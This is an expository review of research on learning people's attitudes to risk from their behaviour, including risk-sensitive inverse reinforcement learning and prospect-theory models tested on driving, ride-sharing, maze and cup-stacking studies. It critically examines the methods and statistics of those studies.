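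Participant 4 followed at about three car lengths, and the fitted envelope had no marked bias and little spread. The two models predicted this driver about equally well, which is expected if the driver was risk-neutral, because the baseline is the special case in which the envelope contains only the true distribution. The relation between prediction gains and risk attitudes is partly circular, because the researchers classify participants by the fitted envelopes as well as by their driving. A driver could also follow closely because they care more about keeping up.

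The cost weights help answer this last question, but less than Singh and colleagues suggest. They describe the two models' weights for participant 2 as extremely similar and conclude that only the risk measure can explain the better predictions. Three of the four weights that govern following distance are similar, but the penalty for getting too close is nearly twice as large in the risk-sensitive model (0.092) as in the baseline (0.047). For participant 5, the baseline has the larger penalty for getting too close, at 0.188 compared with 0.075, and a smaller penalty for falling behind, at 0.231 compared with 0.635. This looks like the problem with the sure 100 dollars, where a model without risk attitudes had to change the reward it attributed to the person. A robot that relied on the baseline's weights would conclude that participant 5 didn't much mind falling behind.

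### Imitation learning with CVaR, and later work

Another line of work from the same period combines CVaR with imitation learning, in which a program copies demonstrated behaviour. It builds on generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a policy until a classifier can no longer distinguish its actions from the demonstrator's. Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017), in *RAIL*, found that GAIL policies often had more very poor runs than the demonstrator, and added a CVaR penalty to reduce them. Their demonstrators were neural-network policies that other researchers had already trained on five simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid figure walk. RAIL had lower tail risk than GAIL on all five tasks, and on three of them its worst tenth of runs was better on average than the demonstrator's. RAIL lowers risk regardless of the demonstrator's preferences, so its results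 are not evidence about human attitudes to risk. Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, instead require the learner's CVaR to be no worse than the demonstrator's. They compare their method with GAIL and RAIL on four simulated control tasks.

The two driving studies are early work, with ten participants each and about a minute of training data per person. The researchers chose the features by hand and gave the models a short, complete list of what the leader could do. Later work on the risk envelope includes *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which proposes a way to pick the demonstrations that will narrow the envelope fastest. Brown, Cui and Niekum's *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) has a similar title but concerns the risk that the robot's learned policy will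 perform badly.

Research on inferring attitudes to risk has continued beyond driving. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (2023) and *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both cite the original 2017 paper. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) cites the extended version, and *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites the risk-sensitive form of GAIL. Singh and colleagues planned to move to an autonomous-car testbed and to settings in which people and robots respond to each other. In their simulator, the leader's manoeuvres never depended on what the follower did.

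## Passengers choosing when to take a ride

The driving studies describe caution as distorted probabilities. In *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017) instead assume that people differ in how they value gains and losses, and infer a value function from a series of choices. Their main example is a ride-sharing passenger who can accept the current price or wait for it to fall. They used real data for the prices and travel times but simulated the passengers. Their experiments therefore test whether the method can recover behaviour they programmed in, which is much easier than predicting what real people will do.

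### Learning from surprises

The model builds on Q-learning, a standard algorithm in which an agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing the best actions afterwards. After each step the agent compares the estimate with what happened. The difference is the temporal-difference error,

$$\delta = r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the next state and the discount factor $\gamma$, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Ordinary Q-learning adds a fraction $\alpha$ of this error to the estimate. Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, generalised earlier work in which the error first passes through a value function $v$:

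$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\,v(\delta).$$

Ratliff and Mazumdar use the same rule. For $v$ they use the curve from prospect theory, with coefficient $k_+$ and exponent $\zeta_+$ for positive errors, and $k_-$ and $\zeta_-$ for negative ones. The reference point is zero, so an outcome worse than the agent expected counts as a loss even if the reward is positive.

Suppose the current estimate is 20, $\gamma$ is 0.95 and the best action in the next state is also worth 20, which discounts to 19. Rewards of 11 and $-9$ then give surprises of $+10$ and $-10$. With $\alpha=0.1$, ordinary Q-learning moves the estimate to 21 or 19. With Tversky and Kahneman's exponents of 0.88 and loss coefficient of 2.25, $v(10)\approx 7.6$ and $v(-10)\approx -17.1$, so the estimate moves to about 20.8 or 18.3.

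If both rewards are equally likely and the next state's value stays at 20, the estimate falls until the average of $v(\delta)$ is zero, at about 15.7. The ordinary estimate would stay around 20. The agent would therefore choose a guaranteed 16 over this gamble.

The model has no probability weighting function, but the curve produces a similar effect. For an outcome that is the better of two and has probability $p$, equal exponents $\zeta$ imply a weight of

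$$w(p)=\frac{1}{1+\left(\dfrac{k_-}{k_+}\cdot\dfrac{1-p}{p}\right)^{1/\zeta}}.$$

With the same parameters as before, a 20 per cent chance of the better outcome gets a weight of about 8 per cent, whereas CPT gives it 26 per cent. The agent values an 80 per cent chance of 130 dollars at about 85.5 dollars, so it takes the certain 100 dollars, as most people do. When both probabilities are divided by four, it values a 25 per cent chance of 100 dollars at 10.2 dollars and a 20 per cent chance of 130 dollars at 9.9 dollars. It still prefers the smaller prize, so the model does not reproduce the common ratio effect.

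Exponents above 1 do better. Shen and colleagues show that a curve with exponents of 2 reproduces CPT's weighting of gains, and when $k_+=k_-$ such a curve also produces the switch to the larger prize. They compare the weights from exponents below 1 to CPT's weighting of losses, but CPT's loss curve also overweights small probabilities. An agent whose learning rule uses prospect theory's value function therefore doesn't behave as prospect theory predicts.

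### Thirty investors

Shen and colleagues tested their model on thirty healthy young adults, who played stockbrokers and could invest 0, 1, 2 or 3 euros at each decision. The game had seven states, and larger investments led to different states from smaller ones. Participants played 80 rounds of three decisions each and had to learn the odds from experience. The boldest path returned 90 on average (standard deviation 14.9), and the most cautious lost 9.75 on average (standard deviation 6.9). Seventeen people mostly took the boldest path, six mostly took the most cautious and seven had no clear preference.

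The researchers fitted ordinary Q-learning, risk-sensitive Q-learning and an expected-utility version that applies the curve to each reward instead of to the surprise. They compared them by the Bayesian information criterion, which favours a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Relative to ordinary Q-learning, the score improved by 500.14 for the risk-sensitive model and by 23.10 for expected utility. The risk-sensitive model's lead over expected utility is large, and expected utility is a stronger baseline than the driving studies used.

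Part of the 477-point gap between the models comes from how the researchers counted parameters. They counted seven for the expected-utility model, but one is redundant, because doubling the utility curve has the same effect on choices as doubling the rationality coefficient. If the scores are totals over 30 people with 240 choices each, removing the redundant parameter would close about 164 points of the gap. The scores must be totals, or nearly so, because random guessing would score only about 665 per person before the penalty for parameters.

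The remaining gap might reflect differences in learning rather than risk. A curve that treats good and bad surprises differently also lets people learn from them at different rates, while the expected-utility model has one learning rate for both. An expected-utility model with two learning rates would have been a fairer comparison. The researchers also fitted and scored the models on the same choices, so the study has no held-out test.

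For most participants, the fitted exponents were below 1 for both kinds of surprise. Shen and colleagues call this consistent with prospect theory, and it does match the theory's value function. However, this curvature reduces the weight of rare outcomes, whereas CPT increases it. The fits could still be right, because people who learn odds from experience may well treat rare events differently from people who read the odds.

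Participants also played the game in a brain scanner. The risk-sensitive model's estimates of $Q$ correlated with activity in the striatum, cingulate cortex and insula, while the ordinary model's estimates did not, even at a lenient threshold. This supports the risk-sensitive model as an account of learning, but it doesn't distinguish attitudes to risk from differences in learning speed.

### When the estimates converge

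To infer preferences from an agent's final behaviour, the observer has to know that learning ends somewhere definite. Shen and colleagues prove that the estimates converge if:

- $v$ is strictly increasing, takes the value zero somewhere and has a slope that stays between two positive limits;
- the agent keeps trying every action in every state;
- the learning rates for each action add up to infinity, but their squares have a finite sum.

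Prospect theory's power functions violate the slope condition. An exponent below 1 makes the slope infinite at zero and brings it toward zero as surprises grow, while an exponent above 1 makes the slope zero at zero and lets it grow without limit. Bounded rewards limit how large surprises can be once the estimates have settled, so the curve's shape beyond that limit doesn't matter. To fix the slope near zero, Shen and colleagues suggest replacing that part of the curve with a short straight line or shifting the curve slightly.

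Ratliff and Mazumdar use a shift. Their $\ell$-prospect function is

$$v(y)=\begin{cases}k_+\left[(y+\epsilon)^{\zeta_+}-\epsilon^{\zeta_+}\right] & y>0\\ -k_-\left[(-y+\epsilon)^{\zeta_-}-\epsilon^{\zeta_-}\right] & y\leq 0,\end{cases}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant that keeps the slope at zero finite and positive. They present the function as new, though its gain side has the same form as one of Shen and colleagues' approximations. Their own contribution is a convergence proof that replaces the limits on the slope everywhere with a condition on the range of surprises that can actually occur. If rewards are bounded, the $\ell$-prospect function meets that condition for any positive coefficients and exponents.

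They also use an exponential curve, $v(y)=e^{\lambda y}$, with a suitable constant subtracted in the update. For this curve, the proof covers only small values of $\lambda$. With rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma=0.95$, as in their first experiment, the limit is about 0.018, but the experiment uses values from $-1$ to 1. The method still recovered those agents' behaviour, so the condition is probably stricter than necessary.

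### From choices back to the value function

The inverse method assumes that the agent has finished learning and that the observer knows the rewards and how the environment works. The vector $\theta$ contains the parameters of the agent's value function. The agent follows the noisily rational model, with the settled estimates $Q^*_\theta$ in place of expected rewards, which gives the policy $\pi_\theta$. The observer looks for the $\theta$ that makes the observed choices most likely, or that minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch, between the observed action frequencies and $\pi_\theta$. The two criteria have the same solution if each state's divergence is weighted by the number of visits to that state.

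A change in $\theta$ alters every estimate, including the estimates for later states that feed into earlier ones. To find the effect without running the whole learning process again for each small change, Ratliff and Mazumdar differentiate the condition that the average of $v_\theta(\delta)$ is zero. With $\phi=\partial Q^*_\theta/\partial\theta$, this gives

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial v_\theta}{\partial\theta}(\delta)+v_\theta'(\delta)\left(\gamma\,\phi(s',a^*)-\phi(s,a)\right)\right]=0,$$

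where $a^*$ is the best action in the next state. The first term is the direct effect of reshaping the curve, and the second is the effect of the changed estimates for the present and next states. Ratliff and Mazumdar prove that repeated substitution solves the equation and gives the gradient for almost every $\theta$. In the earlier example, raising the loss coefficient from 2.25 to 2.35 lowers the settled estimate from about 15.7 to 15.5. The algorithm uses such effects to compute how the likelihood changes, adjusts $\theta$ and repeats. It can stop at a poor solution, so in the first experiment the researchers start it from five random points and keep the best result.

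The passengers' choices don't determine all the parameters. Doubling both $k_+$ and $k_-$ doubles every update but doesn't change the point where the updates average zero, so the final behaviour depends only on the ratio of $k_+$ to $k_-$. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* analyses a broader version of this problem, in which demonstrations in a single environment only partly determine an agent's attitude to risk. Singh and colleagues also object that the method fixes the form of the risk measure and the utility function in advance.

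The same curve applies in every state. Shen and colleagues mention in a footnote that $v$ could differ between states, but keep it fixed for simplicity. Ratliff and Mazumdar (2019), in the journal version of *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, describe people as risk-averse close to a desired state and risk-seeking otherwise. Because the agent's parameters don't depend on its state, this change in risk attitude can come only from the surprises possible in each state.

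### Finding a way through a grid

The first experiment in the 2017 version uses a grid world, a standard test problem in which an agent moves between squares. The agent can move in eight directions. It goes in the one it chooses with probability 0.93 and in each of the other seven with probability 0.01. One kind of square ends the journey with a reward of 1 and another ends it with a reward of $-1$. Some of the remaining squares give a reward of $-0.1$, and the rest give 0.1. The simulated agents took five different routes depending on their parameters, from one that was risk-seeking on gains to one that was strongly averse to losses.

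Ratliff and Mazumdar sampled 1,000 journeys from each agent and fitted a value function of the same type as the agent's. They measured error as the total variation distance between the true and fitted policies, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. An error of 0.01 means that one percentage point of probability is misplaced. The average error over the states was between 0.015 and 0.047 for the original prospect function, between 0.010 and 0.013 for the $\ell$-prospect function and at most 0.0022 for the exponential. Each fitted agent's most likely routes matched those of the true agent.

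These errors measure differences in behaviour rather than in parameters, and different value functions can produce similar behaviour. In a second test, the researchers fitted all three types of value function to 10,000 journeys by an agent with the original prospect function. The error was 0.015 for both prospect functions and 0.054 for the exponential, though the exponential still reproduced the most likely route. Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues ran a similar test in *Gradient–Based Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* and found that a logarithmic value function overestimated how risk-averse the agent was. This failure matters more than the small errors with the correct type, because nobody knows which type is correct for a real person.

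Mazumdar and colleagues did not compare their method with standard IRL, because standard IRL infers a reward that can recreate the behaviour, while their method infers a decision model. In their experiments, they gave the algorithm the true rewards to avoid the ambiguity between rewards and attitudes to risk.

Collecting enough data from people is also difficult. A simulated agent can easily supply 10,000 journeys, but few people make the same decision that many times. Ratliff and Mazumdar prove that the part of the error due to limited data shrinks with the square root of the number of observations in a state, so halving that part takes about four times as much data. The measured errors fell at nearly this rate.

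### Real prices and simulated passengers

In the ride-sharing example, a passenger sees a price multiplier of 1.0, 1.4, 1.8 or 2.2 and can ride or wait. Waiting carries a small penalty. The reward for riding is the passenger's satisfaction minus the fare, and satisfaction declines steadily over time. A passenger who keeps waiting must eventually take the ride at the price at that time.

| Part of the example | Where it came from |
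|---|---|
| Changes in the price multiplier | Washington, D.C. prices, at three-minute intervals, 14–28 November 2016 |
| Travel times | Uber Movement statistics |
| Base, per-mile and per-minute fares | Listed prices for Washington |
| Satisfaction and the cost of waiting | The researchers' assumptions |
| The passenger's value function | The researchers' settings |
| The passenger's choices | Simulation |

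The price data make waiting a realistic gamble. On the reported route, a multiplier of 1.8 at 5 a.m. has a 46 per cent chance of falling at the next step, a 26 per cent chance of staying the same and a 28 per cent chance of rising to 2.2. The average error of the fitted policies was between 0.006 and 0.013 for agents with the original prospect function, and at most 0.0014 for agents with the exponential function. The algorithm therefore also works with realistic prices, but the results provide no information about passengers, because the data include none of their decisions.

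Ratliff and Mazumdar contradict themselves about what a risk-averse passenger would do. A figure caption describes risk-averse agents as less likely to ride, but the text describes them as more likely to. The second description makes more sense, because travel times vary little and riding now removes the uncertainty about later prices. *Verification of Markov Decision Processes with Risk-Sensitive Measures* (2018) has a similar example based on Uber's Washington prices, in which passengers become more likely to ride as time passes, to avoid the risk of a price increase. Those probabilities also come from a model. In the journal version of their work, Ratliff and Mazumdar evaluate the method only on the grid world.

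## Drivers at a yellow light and players in a maze

Kwon and colleagues asked people to make risky choices, then compared how well CPT and the noisily rational model explained those choices. Their first study was an online survey about the yellow light, in which each participant played the driver and chose whether to stop or accelerate. A smaller study used mazes with uncertain rewards. The maze study is the better test because the researchers fitted the models to one maze and tested them on another.

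### The yellow-light survey

The survey's 30 participants were Americans working on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They had to imagine that they were returning a rental car and that the light ahead was yellow. Running a red light would cost them a 500-dollar ticket. Stopping would make them late with the car, and they would pay a fine for that instead. The researchers varied three features of the question:

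- Information: some questions said only that the light would turn red "with some probability". Others stated the exact chance, or implied it by describing earlier drivers. For example, the light had turned red for 19 of the previous 380 cars that accelerated.
- Time: participants had either 8 seconds or as long as they liked.
- Risk: the chance of a red light was either 5% or 95%.

Everyone answered the timed questions before the untimed ones and received the vaguest information first, so any effect of time or information could be due to practice. Practice is less likely to explain differences between risk levels, because those questions came in random order.

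Most participants stopped in every condition. In the conditions that gave them some information about the odds, 55% to 80% stopped, according to a later workshop version of the work by Kwon and colleagues. Stopping is better on average when the chance of red is 95%, but accelerating is better when it is 5%. In separate questions where one option was much better on average, participants chose it 93% of the time, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. Kwon and colleagues conclude that people are most likely to depart from maximizing expected reward when the options have similar expected rewards.

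Neither version of the paper nor the Stanford AI Lab's summary gives the size of the late fine, so it is hard to check how close the options' expected rewards were. If only money matters, the fine must be between 25 and 475 dollars, since accelerating costs $0.05\times500=25$ dollars on average at the lower risk and $0.95\times500=475$ at the higher. A single fine can't be close to both numbers, so if the options had similar expected rewards at both risk levels, the researchers must have used two fines, one slightly above 25 dollars and the other slightly below 475.

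The missing number affects what CPT predicts. If the driver treats all the fines as losses from a reference point of zero, Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 median parameters give a 5% chance of a loss a weight of about 0.11 and a 95% chance a weight of about 0.85. The driver should then stop if the late fine is below the following amounts.

| Chance of red | Expected cost | CPT, 1992 medians |
|---|---|---|
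| 5% | $25 | $41 |
| 95% | $475 | $416 |

At the lower risk, CPT explains why people would stop if the fine was between 25 and 41 dollars. At the higher risk, it predicts bolder driving than expected cost does, because people in the 1992 experiments tended to gamble when a loss was likely. For fines between 416 and 475 dollars at the higher risk, standard CPT predicts that most drivers will accelerate, but most participants stopped. With Kwon and colleagues' rescaled weights, the two limits move to about 46 and 425 dollars, but the pattern is the same.

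### How the researchers scored the models

For each condition, the researchers compared the share of participants who stopped with the share that each model predicted. Their measure was the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{a}P(a)\,\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)},$$

where $P(a)$ is the observed frequency of action $a$ and $Q(a)$ is the predicted probability. The divergence is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they move apart. Suppose 70% of people stop. A model that predicts 50% has a divergence of 0.082, and one that predicts 66% has a divergence of 0.0036. Kwon and colleagues report the logarithm of the divergence, which would be about $-2.5$ for the first model and $-5.6$ for the second if they used natural logarithms. A lower number means a better fit.

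The average score was $-5.7$ for CPT and $-3.3$ for the noisily rational model. If 70% of people had stopped, these scores would correspond to predictions of about 66% and 57%. CPT's improvement came entirely from the questions with a 5% chance of red. When the chance was 95%, the two models did about equally well ($p=0.67$).

Taking the logarithm exaggerates differences between predictions that are already good. In the example, a prediction of 69.6% would score about $-10.2$, so moving from 66% to 69.6% improves the score by more than moving from 57% to 66%, although the smaller correction would hardly ever matter to a car waiting to turn. That correction is also smaller than the uncertainty in the observed share, which has a standard error of about 8 percentage points with 30 participants and a true share of 70%.

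Kwon and colleagues fitted the models with the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm. In its simplest form, the algorithm proposes a small random change to the current parameter values and calculates how likely the observed choices would be under the new ones. It always accepts a change that makes the choices more likely, and it accepts one that makes them less likely with a probability equal to the new likelihood divided by the old one. Suppose 21 of 30 people stopped and the current parameters predict that 70% would. The algorithm would accept parameters that predict 60% about half the time, and parameters that predict 50% about 8% of the time. Over many steps, it visits each set of values in proportion to how plausible it is given the data. The researchers drew 30 independent sets of parameters this way and scored each one.

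### What the fit can show

Kwon and colleagues scored the models on the same choice frequencies they had used to fit them, so the survey has no held-out test. They also seem to have fitted new parameters for each condition, since they describe learning models from the choices in "each of these cases" and plot different average curves for the two risk levels. The fitted CPT model hardly changes the probabilities or rewards at 95%, but at 5% it exaggerates both the chance of a red light and the penalty for running it. The researchers conclude that drivers were risk-neutral at the higher risk and risk-averse at the lower.

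Fitting each risk level separately gives up much of what CPT offers. One set of CPT parameters is supposed to account for behaviour at different odds, because the weighting curve specifies how people treat each probability. The researchers could have fitted the parameters at 95% and used them to predict choices at 5%. Instead, they fitted six parameters, including the rationality coefficient, to what was probably a single percentage in each condition.

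Only some of the six numbers matter in this survey. If every outcome is a fine or nothing, the loss-aversion coefficient $\lambda$ multiplies the values of both actions, so it has the same effect as the rationality coefficient and can't make a driver prefer stopping. The exponent $\beta$ can't either, because values below 1 shrink the large ticket relative to the smaller fine, which favours accelerating. In that case, only the probability weights can explain why most people stopped at 5%. An exaggerated penalty could contribute if the researchers coded making the light as a gain, but they don't report how they turned the outcomes into rewards.

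CPT's score of $-5.7$ is close to what one would expect from any model flexible enough to reproduce whatever people did. A model with no theory of risk, only one adjustable number for the share of people who stop, would have an average score of about $-5.4$ if it were fitted separately to 30 choices in each condition and the number were sampled in the same way. This rough calculation assumes natural logarithms and no prior preference for any share.

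The noisily rational model doesn't have this flexibility. At 95% it can match any majority for stopping by adjusting the rationality coefficient, but at 5% it can't give the option with the lower expected reward a probability above one half. This limit can matter in practice, since most survey participants chose that option. Their choices are evidence against the baseline but provide little support for CPT in particular.

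A follow-up simulation supports the same point. Kwon and colleagues kept the chance of a red light at 95% and varied the share of simulated drivers who accelerated. The models fitted equally well when most drivers stopped, but only CPT could match their behavior when most accelerated. The researchers correctly present this as evidence that CPT can also handle aggressive drivers, but it also means that the opposite survey result would have given CPT the same advantage over the baseline.

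### Samples counted as people

Kwon and colleagues report very strong statistical evidence for CPT, with $t(239)=-11.5$ over all conditions and $t(119)=-17.3$ over those with a 5% chance of red. The number in brackets is the degrees of freedom, which for a paired test is one less than the number of pairs. The first test therefore had 240 pairs of scores, or 30 for each of the eight conditions with some information about the odds.

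Those 30 pairs are almost certainly the 30 sampled sets of parameters rather than the 30 participants, though the paper doesn't say so explicitly. In the researchers' online cup-stacking study, 50 people took part, but the test has only 29 degrees of freedom. The divergence also compares a model with the combined answers of the whole group, so a single participant has no score to enter into the test.

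The $p$-values therefore measure how consistently the fitted parameters differ, not how well the result would hold for other drivers. If the researchers had drawn 3,000 samples per condition instead of 30, the $t$-values would have grown about tenfold, even with no more people surveyed. All the samples are also fitted to the same 30 people's choices, so any peculiarity of those people affects every sample.

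A test that counts people would be easy to run. If half of all drivers stopped at a 5% risk, fewer than 1 in 1,000 samples of 30 drivers would include 24 or more who stopped, but about 29% of samples would include 17 or more. The largest majority in the survey, 80%, is therefore convincing evidence that most such people would stop, but a majority of 57% is not. Combining the conditions would require some care because the same people answered in all of them.

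### The missing baseline and the reply on overfitting

The survey has no expected-utility baseline, although a curved utility function could also predict that most people stop. Suppose the late fine at the lower risk was 30 dollars and the pain of a loss grows with the power 1.1 of its size. The pain of the fine is then 42 and the expected pain of a 5% chance of the ticket is 47, so the driver stops. At a 95% risk, the same driver stops for any late fine up to about 477 dollars. Within that limit, one extra parameter with the same value at both risk levels would predict both majorities. CPT with the 1992 medians could do so only if the fine at the higher risk was low enough.

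Kwon and colleagues respond to the risk of overfitting by pointing out that they fitted both models to the same amount of data in all their studies. This rules out one unfair advantage, but overfitting also depends on the number of parameters. With the same 30 answers, the model with more parameters can more easily fit chance patterns in the sample.

The yellow-light survey has only two probabilities and one choice per person in each condition. In laboratory studies of risk attitudes, each person typically makes far more choices, at different odds. *Application*, a tutorial chapter on estimating risk preferences, uses data from 175 undergraduates who each chose one lottery from each of 100 pairs. With that many choices, a researcher can set some aside for testing and still estimate a person's curve from the rest.

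*Robot Navigation in Risky, Crowded Environments* (Suresh, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) compared three risk models using the choices of 82 people. Participants saw a plan of a supermarket during the COVID-19 pandemic, imagined being paid shoppers, and picked one of three routes to the milk. The shortest route took 5 minutes and had the most sick people on it, the longest took 20 minutes and had the fewest, and the third was in between. Over nine trials, the researchers varied how ill the other shoppers were and how likely they were to cough on the participant. The researchers report that CPT captured people's choices more accurately than CVaR or expected risk.

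Their measure of error made it impossible for CPT to lose. The researchers worked out three patterns of choice: one that follows expected risk, one that is risk-averse and one that is insensitive to risk. For each participant, they added up the differences between the chosen routes and each pattern, which gives the deviations $J^{\text{exp}}$, $J^{\text{av}}$ and $J^{\text{ins}}$. They then defined the errors of the three models as

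$$J^{\text{ER}}=J^{\text{exp}},\qquad J^{\text{CVaR}}=\min\{J^{\text{exp}},J^{\text{av}}\},\qquad J^{\text{CPT}}=\min\{J^{\text{exp}},J^{\text{av}},J^{\text{ins}}\}.$$

The minimum of three numbers can't exceed the minimum of two of them, so CPT would have done at least as well as the other models even if participants had chosen routes at random. Suresh and colleagues justify the definition by arguing that CPT can represent all three patterns while CVaR can represent only two. That may be true, but it is a property of the models, so data from participants can't confirm or refute it. The study does give some evidence that people depart from expected risk, since most of the participants' choices didn't follow that pattern. Participants' ratings of how much they like taking risks didn't correlate with the routes they chose.

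### Seventeen players and two mazes

The maze study, described in an appendix by Kwon and colleagues, tests the models on new behaviour. Seventeen people with a median age of 23 played two maze games. Each game had two grids of 17 by 15 squares with the same walls, one starting square and two possible goals, but different rewards on some squares. Players could see the rewards in both grids but didn't know which grid they were in, only that the probability was 95% for the first and 5% for the second.

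Players had two minutes per game and only enough moves to reach a goal by a shortest route, so they couldn't collect everything. The time limit was meant to make it very hard to calculate the best route exactly. The researchers fitted both models to each player's route through one maze and averaged the sampled parameters. They then calculated how likely the player's route through the other maze was under each model. CPT explained these test routes better ($p<0.05$, paired $t$-test). Each player supplies one pair of scores, so the test appears to treat each player as one observation.

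Two choices in the test maze show where the models differ. The workshop version by Kwon and colleagues gives the rewards on each road in both grids. The table adds each road's expected value and its CPT value, calculated with the 1992 medians, with each choice considered separately.

| Road | First grid (95%) | Second grid (5%) | Expected reward | CPT value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 0 | 25 | 1.25 | 2.24 |
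| Sure reward | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.84 |
| Risk of a large loss | 1.6 | −8.4 | 1.10 | −0.43 |
| Nearly constant reward | 0.9 | 1 | 0.905 | 0.92 |

Twelve of the 17 players took the long shot over the sure 2 points, although the long shot was worth less on average. Fifteen gave up the third road's higher average reward to avoid its 5% chance of ending 10 points lower. So at least 10 players made both choices, and looked risk-seeking at one fork and risk-averse at another within the same two minutes.

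CPT predicts both choices with one set of parameters. For the long shot, a 5% chance of a gain has a weight of about 0.132, and 25 points have a value of $25^{0.88}\approx 17.0$. The product is 2.24, which is higher than the sure reward's value of $2^{0.88}\approx 1.84$. At the other fork, a 5% chance of a loss has a weight of about 0.111, more than double its probability.

Loss aversion also discourages players from risking the large loss, but the probability weights alone are enough to make the safer road preferable. If rewards count at face value and only the probabilities change, the risky road is worth about 0.33 and the safer one about 0.91. Overweighting a small probability makes a rare prize more attractive and a rare disaster more frightening, which favours both of the choices that most players made.

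Unlike the answers to the yellow-light survey, these choices are also hard to explain with expected utility. For the long shot to beat the sure reward, 25 points must be worth more than 20 times as much as 2 points, although 25 is only 12.5 times 2. Extra points would have to become more valuable as the player collected more, which is the opposite of the usual assumption. A utility function that did this and also penalised losses heavily could still produce both choices.

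A mistaken belief would be a simpler explanation. Someone who maximises expected reward but thinks the second grid has a probability of 10% would take the long shot, which would be worth 2.5 points against 2 for the alternative. They would also avoid the large loss, because the risky road would be worth 0.60 and the safer one 0.91. Any believed probability above 8% leads to both choices. The game told players the true probability, but with two minutes to plan a route, they may well have reacted to the large numbers without calculating the expected reward. A noisily rational model with one extra parameter for the believed probability would have been an informative baseline.

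The held-out test makes overfitting a less likely explanation for CPT's advantage, because parameters that fit only the noise in one route should predict the next one badly. However, it doesn't show that the model learned each player's attitude to risk. One short route provides little information about six parameters, so the averages may depend heavily on the ranges the researchers allowed, which were 0 to 1 for all four exponents. Suppose an algorithm learned nothing from a player, set each exponent to the midpoint of 0.5 and weighed losses and gains equally. The road with the large loss would then be worth about 0.49 and the safer one about 0.96, so CPT would predict the cautious choice that 15 players made, even with no data about them. It would not predict the long shot, which would be worth about 0.8 against 1.4 for the sure reward.

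The improvement may thus come partly from a tendency that most people share. The researchers could have checked this by testing the 1992 medians on the same routes, or by predicting each player's choices with another player's parameters. If those predictions had done as well, the individual fitting would have added nothing. A shared tendency could still be useful to a robot, which could predict a stranger's choices without fitting anything.

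### Cautious now, risk-neutral later

A route through a maze involves several choices, so the models have to value the squares that a move leads to. Kwon and colleagues do this with value iteration, a standard algorithm that computes the best total reward obtainable from each state. Without discounting, and with no robot in the maze, the values satisfy

$$V(s)=\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R(s,a,s')+V(s')\right],$$

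where $s'$ is the state that follows action $a$ in state $s$. The algorithm starts with rough values for all the states and recalculates each from its neighbours until the numbers stop changing. CPT enters only after this. The model applies the value function and the probability weights to the finished values $V(s')$ and then uses the exponential formula to predict the next move.

The expectation and maximum in the formula are the ordinary ones, without loss aversion or distorted probabilities. The modelled person is therefore sensitive to risk in the present choice but expects to maximise average reward in every later one. At the next fork, the model applies CPT again, so the person may not make the choice the earlier calculation assumed. If someone will certainly avoid a dangerous road, the values of the squares leading to it should reflect that, but the model calculates them as if a risk-neutral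 person would make the later choices. The nested risk measures in Singh and colleagues' driving study avoid this problem because they assess risk at the later stage as well.

In the mazes, the formula also assumes that the player will know the grid when choosing later moves, because each value belongs to a state that includes the grid. At the fork with the large loss, the best road is worth 1.6 in the first grid and 1 in the second. In the model, a player deciding whether to approach that fork expects one of those two rewards and faces no danger. A real player who still doesn't know the grid has to choose between risking a loss of 8.4 points and settling for about 0.9. Unless rewards collected along the way reveal the grid, the model overvalues roads that lead to risky forks.

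This affects both models, because both use the same values, but it doesn't affect them equally. CPT's curves can be adjusted to compensate for an error in the values, while the noisily rational model can only add noise. The appendix reports the likelihood of whole routes without separating early moves from late ones. Comparing the models only on moves at the last fork before a goal would test CPT's treatment of risk more directly, because there are no later choices to misjudge.

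## Stacking cups with a robot arm

In the yellow-light and maze studies, no robot acted on the models' predictions. Kwon and colleagues also tested whether better predictions help a robot that shares a task with a person. In this study, a person and a one-armed Fetch robot stacked five cups into a tower.

They could build either of two towers. The stable tower took more effort but never fell, and it earned 20 points. The unstable one was quicker to build and earned 105 points if it stood, but it fell 80% of the time and earned nothing. On average it was worth $0.2\times105=21$ points, one more than the stable tower. The noisily rational model therefore can't give the stable tower a probability above one half.

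### Fifty answers online

Kwon and colleagues first surveyed 50 people online, 14 from Stanford and 36 from Mechanical Turk. Participants saw the points for each tower but not the odds. Instead, they watched five videos of people building each tower with the robot. The stable tower stood in all five, and the unstable tower stood in one. Afterward, 84% of participants chose the stable tower, according to the Stanford AI Lab.

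The average log KL divergence was $-8.7$ for CPT and $-1.3$ for the noisily rational model, where lower is better. A coin flip would have done about as well as the noisily rational model. If 84% of people choose the stable tower and a model predicts 50%, the divergence is

$$0.84\ln\frac{0.84}{0.5}+0.16\ln\frac{0.16}{0.5}\approx 0.253,$$

and its logarithm is $-1.37$. With a share of 85%, it would be $-1.31$. Any positive rationality coefficient makes the prediction for the stable tower slightly worse than a coin flip, and a prediction of 49% gives $-1.32$ for the actual share of 84%. So the baseline was at its limit, and more data could not have improved it. The match also suggests that the researchers used natural logarithms.

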